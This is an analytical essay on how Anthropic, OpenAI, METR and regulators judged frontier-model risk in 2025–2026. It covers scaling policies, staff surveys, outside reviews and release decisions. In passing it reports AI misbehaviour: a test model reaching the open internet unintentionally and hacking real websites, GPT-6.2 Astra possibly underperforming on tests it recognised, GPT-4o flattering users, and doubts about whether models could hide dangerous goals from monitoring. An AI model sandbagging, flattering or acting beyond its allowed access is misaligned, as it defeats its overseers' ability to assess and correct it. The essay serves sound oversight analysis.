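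Anthropic's own plan and the industry standard are similar for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard there but does not guarantee it. The two differ much more for models that automate AI research, where the standard sets a result to prove and the plan lists work to do. Under the industry standard, a developer would have to argue strongly that even teams backed by a major state, or malicious insiders, could not do catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. The controls on insiders would have to apply to the chief executive too. Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' conduct more thoroughly, and get better at finding holes in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look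 for them.

Risk Reports now serve part of the purpose of the old fixed levels. Besides weighing benefits against risks, Anthropic must estimate in each report the absolute risk from each threat with its safeguards in place, and give an overall assessment. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

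Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains an example of such an argument. The part on models that might act against their developers rests on eight claims, most of them graded in words. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but much less so if they share a weakness, such as tests that the model recognises as tests. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations. Careful readers could accept all four supporting claims and still disagree about whether such misalignment is "very unlikely" or just "unlikely".

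### A threshold that is hard to define

Anthropic has rewritten the threshold for automated AI research several times. It is currently met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means making two normal years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

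In July 2026 Anthropic decided that steady progress would not meet its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, even if progress would have slowed without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is supposed to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration in which AI improves itself. Someone could reasonably have read the earlier wording the other way, since AI would contribute just as much whether it kept progress steady or sped it up.

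OpenAI's fivefold test measures much the same thing against a different baseline. If AI tripled the speed of a company's research, the company would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but would still be well short of OpenAI's. On crossing its own threshold, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified safeguards, while Anthropic would have to carry out its plan.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing to US regulators that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that according to the system card for Anthropic's newest model, dated the day before, the model itself had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the company's pace and the system card concerns one model. Zinner also explains that a forecast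 may be the right basis because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for them would decide too late.

Outsiders cannot check the forecast, and it is unclear which duties now apply. Anthropic requires outside review of Risk Reports that are heavily redacted and cover "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold based on models that do not exist yet, somebody has to decide whether any current model counts. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

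### Who approves at Anthropic

Internal specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision afterwards, along with the report and the internal criticism.

Anthropic requires extra approval only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The report must then also compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. These requirements are a real check on the argument that is easiest to abuse. But Anthropic does not say who decides whether the role was "major", and it has the Responsible Scaling Officer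 interpret the policy. That officer is one of the two people whose decision the extra approval is supposed to check, and may therefore also decide whether the approval is needed.

Anthropic handled redactions better. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks it is. Any one of them can therefore bring in an outside reviewer, at least for reports on highly capable models.

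The Trust's direct powers, its briefings and its say over outside reviews, mostly concern information. Anthropic consults the Trust about changes to the policy, but the board approves them. The Trust can't veto an ordinary release. Its strongest power is indirect, because it elects most of the directors, and directors can replace a chief executive.

Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and they should not depend on companies like it for their survival. They have 30 days to comment publicly on the report's reasoning, conclusions and redactions. They cannot stop a release, and the board and the Trust may finish their own review first, though Anthropic hopes to have the outside review come first in future. Each year, a third party separately checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

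Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every model. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of a publicly released model only if that model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. For other releases, the practical control is the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval of the deployment decision.

Anthropic's staff have some power to object. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and others see a version with few redactions. Until July 2026 everyone with ordinary clearance received the full version, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on such reports.

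### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on all developers, so one company can't contain it by limiting only its own models. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

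The argument depends on two predictions: that competitors would not slow down if Anthropic did, and that Anthropic prevents more harm by staying at the frontier than its own models add. No test of a model can establish either prediction, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was too short to provide much evidence about a long one.

Critics such as Nathan Calvin have a point about the loss of the commitment to stop unilaterally. Such a commitment matters most when it is hardest to keep, which is when competitors are pressing ahead, and the new policy is weakest in those circumstances.

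Defenders can point to the promises Anthropic still makes about competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay. Conditional promises like these are a normal way for rivals to cooperate, because nobody has to act first on their own.

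Anthropic admits that it will often be unsure how close its rivals are, and in that case neither of its promises to delay applies. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model before it may relax its safeguards, so the safeguards stay in place while it is uncertain. OpenAI's text is therefore more cautious on this point, although Anthropic's policy as a whole requires much more explanation.

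Anthropic replies that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this right, and in April 2026 it added a statement saying so. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He now wants development to slow down, but he still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He also thinks a company can improve other companies' practices by example. When new recruits turn down other companies because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell those companies why, and he reports that the companies then nearly always become more interested in adopting it.

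That account supports the critics as much as it supports Anthropic. If one company's visible commitments change what others do, a unilateral promise to stop might have influenced them too, and withdrawing it may have influenced them in the opposite direction. Amodei also admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but speeds the field up.

The critics are right that the policy commits Anthropic to less than before. The best defence of the change is that the company might not have kept its old promise when tested, since it had already loosened several of its exact requirements when they became inconvenient or seemed unhelpful. Public reasoning that outsiders can criticise may be worth more than a promise the company would rewrite under pressure, depending on how much of the reasoning is left unredacted.

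### What the law adds

OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with legal duties in mind, but still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The Californian statute is the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI supports the EU's AI Act. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for such laws, which helps explain why the laws require much the same things.

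According to OpenAI, California requires a developer to publish its methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, issue a transparency report on the models the law covers, and report critical safety incidents. The European code asks for a public summary of the company's safety framework and a report on each covered model. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer be. It must reassess the risk and update the report if the grounds for that judgement weaken substantially, for example after a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do.

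OpenAI's most direct commitment on release is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level until it has added enough protection. The company decides what is acceptable. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do, adds a safety margin and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. The process it describes does not require a regulator to approve a release in advance.

| Document | What staff can measure | What needs judgement | Who has the last word | Whether benefits or rivals count |
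|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Test scores against warning levels set in advance; how well safeguards resist attack | Whether a model has crossed a threshold; whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The chief executive or a delegate, unless the board reverses the decision | Benefits are not among the advisory group's grounds; rivals' models count, and can lower the safeguards required |
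| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Test scores; the pace of AI progress against a baseline | Whether the case for safety is strong; whether benefits justify risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Both count, and the Risk Report must explain how |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Test scores that indicate a risk tier | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | As in the Preparedness Framework, with an Irish board overseeing risk for EU purposes | Neither is among the stated grounds for accepting risk |

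The legal document covers smaller disasters than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count only under the legal document. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy and deals with the numerical definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

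OpenAI had dropped manipulation of public opinion from its own framework, but it returns in the legal one. OpenAI has not yet defined any tiers for this risk, so the document sets no level at which it would stop a release. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

Amodei and Anthropic want the law to go further. The legislation Amodei outlined in November 2026 would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the overall pace at the frontier. In its policy, Anthropic proposes that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. The third parties would have to decide what counts as "a strong argument", as Anthropic's own officers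 do now, but they would not be selling the model.

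## Cases in which several parties judged the same evidence

Outsiders have already tried something like the role Anthropic proposes for third parties. Early in 2026, METR, the independent testing organisation, twice read Anthropic's written case that a model was safe and published a verdict on each main claim. Later that year, Anthropic's senior staff, an outside commentator and one of the company's own models all disputed parts of its August Risk Report, and several groups tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These cases come closest to testing directly whether people with the same evidence and criteria reach the same verdict, although those involved rarely had exactly the same evidence.

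### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, rated the current risk from automated research "very low". The worry is that AI models could do research with little human help, and that fields such as AI or weapons development would then advance faster than governments could adapt. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher and therefore could not replace a whole research staff.

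Anthropic's tests no longer supported this argument well. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set of internal research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, slightly above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had been using to rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50 per cent chance that better software and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

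Anthropic reported that no participant thought so. Staff said the model could not manage vague, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, or to between 1.3 and 8 times its previous level. Their estimates may have varied so widely because they do different jobs.

Their first answers to the main question had also differed. Eleven of the 16 chose "unlikely", three called a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic questioned the other five again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic later told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent,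 four of them after a second conversation, and that one gave no answer.

It made sense to ask again, because an answer to the wrong question is useless. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied danger, so the check could only reduce the number of worrying answers. Some of the other eleven may have made the opposite mistake and imagined a harder threshold than the real one, and Anthropic could not have found this out without asking them too.

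### What METR accepted and rejected

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each problem by severity. A significant issue casts meaningful doubt on a claim, and a critical issue would have made METR reject the report's conclusion. METR found several significant issues and no critical ones.

The lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent and someone who put it at 0.1 per cent would have ticked the same box. A model that can replace a junior researcher doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe, which would take several further steps, but fifteen answers of "below 50 per cent" are weak support for calling the risk "very low".

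METR also doubted that staff could answer the question accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of forecasts about what a model could do with better tools when the forecaster had barely used the model.

METR treated the wording and the sample size as minor issues. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought the wording could nudge people towards lower answers. The second round of questions might also have nudged them that way, though METR saw only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure.

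METR raised two other significant issues that even a perfect survey would not have resolved. Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still accelerate dramatically if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that models would automate AI research before other fields, such as weapons research, and so treated it as an early warning for them. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

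In its table of ratings, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was "uncertain" whether the first claim was enough to establish even that the risk was low. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests indicated that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any important field.

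A release committee would not have had all the evidence that persuaded METR, because METR finished its review in late April, after the model had been in public use for months. METR's agreement therefore supports the rating as of April much more than it supports relying on the survey in February. In Anthropic's defence, the company knew more than it published. It privately sent METR details of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, and METR counted these as meaningful evidence of lower risk, though not enough without outside evidence.

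### The corrections and the veto

METR began the review on 6 March 2026 with a confidential supplement from Anthropic. It sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions, one about the report as it stood and one that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

METR expected Anthropic to disclose that one participant had never directly answered, and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", as the survey question had done. It therefore dropped one significant and one minor issue from the updated version, but recommended that people read the original. The two corrections made the description of the survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence. The 50 per cent box, the leading heading, the gap in the argument and the rating all remained.

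Better evidence would have been easy to collect. METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, recording how long each participant had used the model, and either adding an answer such as "below 1 per cent" or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic removed nothing. It could also veto publication, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

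A company's veto over publication can distort the public record even if it is never used, because a reviewer who hopes to publish may soften a harsh verdict. One protection was that Anthropic let METR disclose from the start that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have noticed if no review appeared. To its credit, Anthropic also let METR publish the finding that the company's evidence was inadequate. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have allowed METR to publish a review that rejected the company's conclusion.

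### The sabotage report on the same model

METR had already reviewed a different Anthropic report on Opus 4.6, about the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own inside an organisation. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates the reasoning behind each main claim separately from METR's agreement with the claim.

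| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The overall risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
| Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
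| Limits on its abilities, together with monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

METR was uncertain whether the model could have hidden dangerous goals. This uncertainty matters more than its place in the table suggests, because an assessment that finds no such goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them. METR still accepted the assessment's finding and agreed with the overall rating. It wrote that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. As with the survey, part of its confidence came from evidence that only a release could produce.

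METR agreed with Anthropic on five of the eight ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and mostly agreed on the other three. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in a second review. METR (2026) published both versions on 12 March.

The sabotage report also used the staff survey and reported its result as 0 of 16. METR objected in its first review that this somewhat overstated the result, but it believed that all five doubters had changed their answers. It learned only while reviewing the Risk Report that one had not. METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report, but it still repeated the error because it relied on the company's summary of conversations it had not seen.

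An earlier pilot in 2025 had a similar outcome. Sam Bowman of Anthropic recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR and an internal team with access to all the same information wrote separate critiques of the company's argument. The internal team disputed some of the framing and METR disputed some of the details, but both accepted that the risk was very low.

### How "very low" became "low"

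Anthropic gradually raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developers would object to. Its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, described the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later, the August Risk Report raised the rating to "low".

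Anthropic wrote in that report that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It still raised the rating, which is consistent if the rating covers the chance that the arguments are wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of danger is 0.1 per cent if the argument is sound and 5 per cent if it contains a flaw that nobody has noticed. If the chance of such a flaw is 2 per cent, the overall probability of danger is

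0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.2%

If surprising incidents elsewhere raise the chance of a flaw to 20 per cent, it becomes

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%

Nobody has found a mistake in the argument, and none of its steps have changed. But Nadia, who accepts at most a 1 per cent probability of danger, would now hold back a model that she would have released a month earlier.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the decision to make the change was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The quotation comes from Claude Mythos 5's 24-minute review of Anthropic's draft report, and Anthropic included the review in the published report. The company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what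 the company knew.

Claude began its review by acknowledging its conflict of interest in judging an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that Claude rated among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that the first two would have been worth covering in more detail, given more time.

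The model's criticisms of the report deserve more trust than its praise, because a model with hidden aims would have a reason to call a report about itself faithful but little reason to say it was too reassuring. The model also had access to material that outside readers lack. But Anthropic chose what to publish, and the criticisms did not change the rating.

The strongest published challenge to Anthropic's "very low" risk rating came from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted several of Anthropic's eight claims but thought "very low" would be misleading at best, and was inclined towards "medium". He found the arguments weaker than he had expected, which made him less confident that the risk was low. He also argued that the overall rating had to be at least "low", because Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" in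 one of the eight claims, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that "very low" described only naturally emerging misalignment, the kind its main analysis covers.

Mowshowitz also questioned whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, which the company relies on its monitoring to catch. He pointed out that a model under test had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, with three incidents of hacking real websites, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic treated the recent incidents as a reason to be less sure of its argument, while Mowshowitz saw this episode as direct evidence against a step in that argument.

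He also wrote that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Two people could therefore agree that a risk is about 0.5 per cent and still choose different words for it.

### Ratings that moved for other reasons

Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", this time because it had missed a gap in its filters. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models.

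When Anthropic searched these conversations afterwards, its software flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from people it had hired to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the hired testers' conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. The people who chose "very low" in February had incomplete evidence, so their verdict is weak evidence of how they would have weighed the full record.

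A verdict can also stay the same because the developer changes the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, a reviewer with the same test results might well have reached the opposite verdict. Mowshowitz thought the new wording described a reasonable main danger but worried about considering only that danger.

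The question in the February survey has also become harder to answer. Mowshowitz noted that by August many of Anthropic's engineers were starting to say that models could replace junior employees within several months. The company now also uses a measured test, in which models diagnose the causes of problems its staff have already solved. Its strongest internal model scored 62.8 per cent, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 per cent would indicate that a model could replace its researchers. According to an article carried by Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was less confident in this than before.

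### The outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, includes results from several outside groups, which Mowshowitz compared in his newsletter. On biology, OpenAI's own tests for the High threshold showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, and its harder tests for the Critical threshold showed a small improvement. Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found both improvements and declines, and two leading experts judged the model weak overall at thinking up new threats. OpenAI rated the model High in biology.

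These testers judged the same model using different tests, so they produced different evidence. A model may have improved greatly at the tasks Sequitur set and still be poor at inventing threats. Mowshowitz suspected a more worrying explanation, that the model had recognised it was being tested and performed below its ability. He saw possible signs of this in its answers to SecureBio and in some work for the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra.

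If Mowshowitz is right, the committee should not just average the results. A high score is better evidence of what a model can do than a low one, because a model may fail a test it could have passed but can hardly pass one beyond its ability, unless the test is faulty or it has seen the answers. Sequitur's finding should therefore count for more than the others, provided its tests were sound. Mowshowitz doubted that the model was Critical in biology but wasn't confident, and OpenAI had begun to prepare for crossing that threshold.

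The testers' findings on cybersecurity may not conflict. The AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while the testing firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The institute compared the model with all its rivals and Irregular compared it with its predecessor, so both would be right if GPT-6 Astra was already at the frontier. No result could have raised OpenAI's rating of the model, which was already Critical, the highest level.

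### Where each disagreement arose

People who review the same evidence can disagree about how likely harm is, how much proof to require, how to weight their criteria, or whose losses to count. The table groups the published disputes by these points of disagreement.

| Dispute | Parties | Where they parted |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the staff survey established "very low" | Anthropic and METR | Proof required |
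| Whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals | Anthropic and METR | Likelihood, and the proof required to rule it out |
| Whether to raise the misalignment rating in August | Senior staff at Anthropic | Probably proof: how far to trust an argument after surprising incidents |
| Whether that rating should be "low" or "medium" | Anthropic and Mowshowitz | Likelihood, and perhaps the meaning of the words |
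| Whether to publish a version of the redacted incident | Anthropic and Claude's review | Weighting of openness against confidentiality |
| Whether Risk Reports should cover cyberattacks and harm that a model causes incidentally | Anthropic and Mowshowitz | Which losses count |
| How far GPT-6.2 Astra had improved in biology | OpenAI, Sequitur, SecureBio and two experts | Likelihood, based on different tests |
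| How far it had improved in cybersecurity | The AI Security Institute and Irregular | Possibly nowhere |

The entry for Anthropic's senior staff is the least certain, because people on either side may have had several reasons. Anthropic conceded that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, which suggests that the staff disagreed about how much proof was needed. But some may have thought harm more likely than others did.

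Most of the disputes are about likelihood or proof, and only two are about weighting or losses, mainly because of what the companies asked outside reviewers to do. METR assessed claims about risk but did not review the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because of the benefits of the company staying at the frontier. OpenAI's outside testers measured abilities and did not vote on the release. Reviewers who never have to compare a benefit with a danger have few chances to show how they would weight them, so the published cases can't show that, inside a company, weighting matters less than evidence.

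### What so few cases cannot establish

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in the 2025 pilot and in both of its 2026 reviews. These three agreements are weak evidence of how often independent reviewers agree with developers. If METR rejected 30 per cent of such conclusions in the long run, it would still accept three in a row about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The reviews were also far from independent of one another, since the same organisation reviewed the same developer each time and two of the reviews were about the same model.

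Reviewers also knew Anthropic's rating of "very low" before they formed their own, which may have brought them closer to it than if they had started with only the test results. Nobody recorded an independent verdict first, so the effect of the company's rating on METR cannot be measured.

Events can't easily settle who was right either. If the true probability of a model causing a catastrophe were 1 per cent, there would be a 99 per cent chance of seeing none, and if it were 0.1 per cent, that chance would be 99.9 per cent. Months of public use can show that a model isn't replacing researchers, because that would be visible, but they reveal little about whether the risk of disaster is "low" or "very low".

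The published cases are also a selected sample, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that publish criticism of their own safety arguments may differ from those that do not. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report when the report came out. Disagreements may leave no public document if the company holds the model back or a safety researcher gives way in a meeting.

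## Release decisions of 2025 and 2026 and the reasons given

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the accounts of their own release decisions, and journalists often had little else to go on. These accounts are good evidence for dates, promises and embarrassing admissions, but poor evidence for motives, since few companies would announce that they released a model to keep up with a rival. A series of cases can still show which reasons a company was willing to give in public and whether it stuck to them in later releases.

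### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. A week later the company published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of its mistake. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI had mixed evidence before it launched the new version of GPT-4o. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model in sessions OpenAI called "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others worried more about changes in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and no test before launch measured it.

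OpenAI says the choice was whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It does not name the people who made the choice. They launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and by 25 April everyone had it. The update flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call".

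The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial then used those ratings as one of its measures. The model had learned to win approval, so its good ratings were little evidence that its answers were good for people. OpenAI thinks the new reward, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

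OpenAI told this story because the launch failed, and it did not say how often testers had felt uneasy before updates that went well, so the story doesn't show that uneasy testers are usually right. If testers are always uneasy before a bad update, their unease raises the odds of a bad one by a factor of only 1.25 when they are also uneasy before eight good updates in ten, but tenfold when they are uneasy before one good update in ten. A company could find out which is closer to the truth by recording its testers' impressions and what happened after each update.

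It was not clear that a needless delay would have been worse than a bad launch. Holding back a modest update for two weeks would have done OpenAI little harm, which was a reason to wait even on a vague warning. But the company could undo the launch within days, as it did, and this limited the harm. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone compared the two risks.

Afterwards OpenAI changed how much weight it gave each kind of evidence. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when staff could not measure them exactly and even when user trials looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for volunteers. OpenAI had to apply the promise about deception seventeen months later.

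### Claude Mythos Preview and the two-version release

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking, which also made it valuable to people who repair software. Anthropic's own rules did not require the restriction. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and could instead have released the model to everyone with safeguards or kept it inside the company.

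Anthropic then released its next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users, and later did the same with version 5.1.

Releasing two versions of a model can end a disagreement about how to weigh safety against usefulness without anyone changing their mind. In the invented committee, the members gave safety 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the weight and wanted to hold the model, limit its release and release it fully, respectively. If they agree to score a two-version release 7.5 for safety and 8 for usefulness, its total is 7.6 for the most cautious member, against 7.4 for holding the model. It is 7.75 for the middle member, against 6.5 for a limited release, and 7.9 for the third, against 7.8 for full release, so all three now prefer it. The agreement is fragile, though, because if the most cautious member doubts the filters on the public version and scores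 the option's safety at 7.2, her total falls to 7.36 and she goes back to preferring to hold the model.

Nobody can know whether withholding Mythos Preview prevented any attacks, because there was no general release to compare against. Amodei later listed the delay among the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. It probably did cost the company sales, but he was defending Anthropic's record and had every reason to choose examples that flattered it. Restricting the model did not satisfy the US government. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the model's abilities prompted regulatory scrutiny, and that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September.

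### The US government steps in

Anthropic had judged its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, fit to release, but the US government disagreed. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw both models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

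Export controls restrict who abroad may obtain a technology, so by choosing them the department was probably giving more weight to foreign access than Anthropic had, and less to the customers who lost a working product overnight. But officials may instead have had evidence that Anthropic lacked, or have read the same evidence more pessimistically. The department also bore less of the harm from three weeks without the models than Anthropic did, just as a company may bear only a tenth of the harm from a bad release.

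Outsiders are unlikely to find out which explanation is right. The administration has since set up a voluntary review that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it". After June, a developer that declined the review would have had to wonder whether the government would act anyway, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

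### August 2026: OpenAI pauses and Anthropic does not

OpenAI tested Astra internally for a few days. On the night of 6 August, its staff concluded from the results and from experts' assessments that they could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI announced this the next day, after first giving the news to Axios, which reported it in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

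OpenAI had not established that the model was Critical, but it slowed the release instead of carrying on while it gathered better evidence. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It isolated its test environments, encrypted the model's weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, with staff ready to interrupt risky activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power, which suggests that the company was not acting only to look careful.

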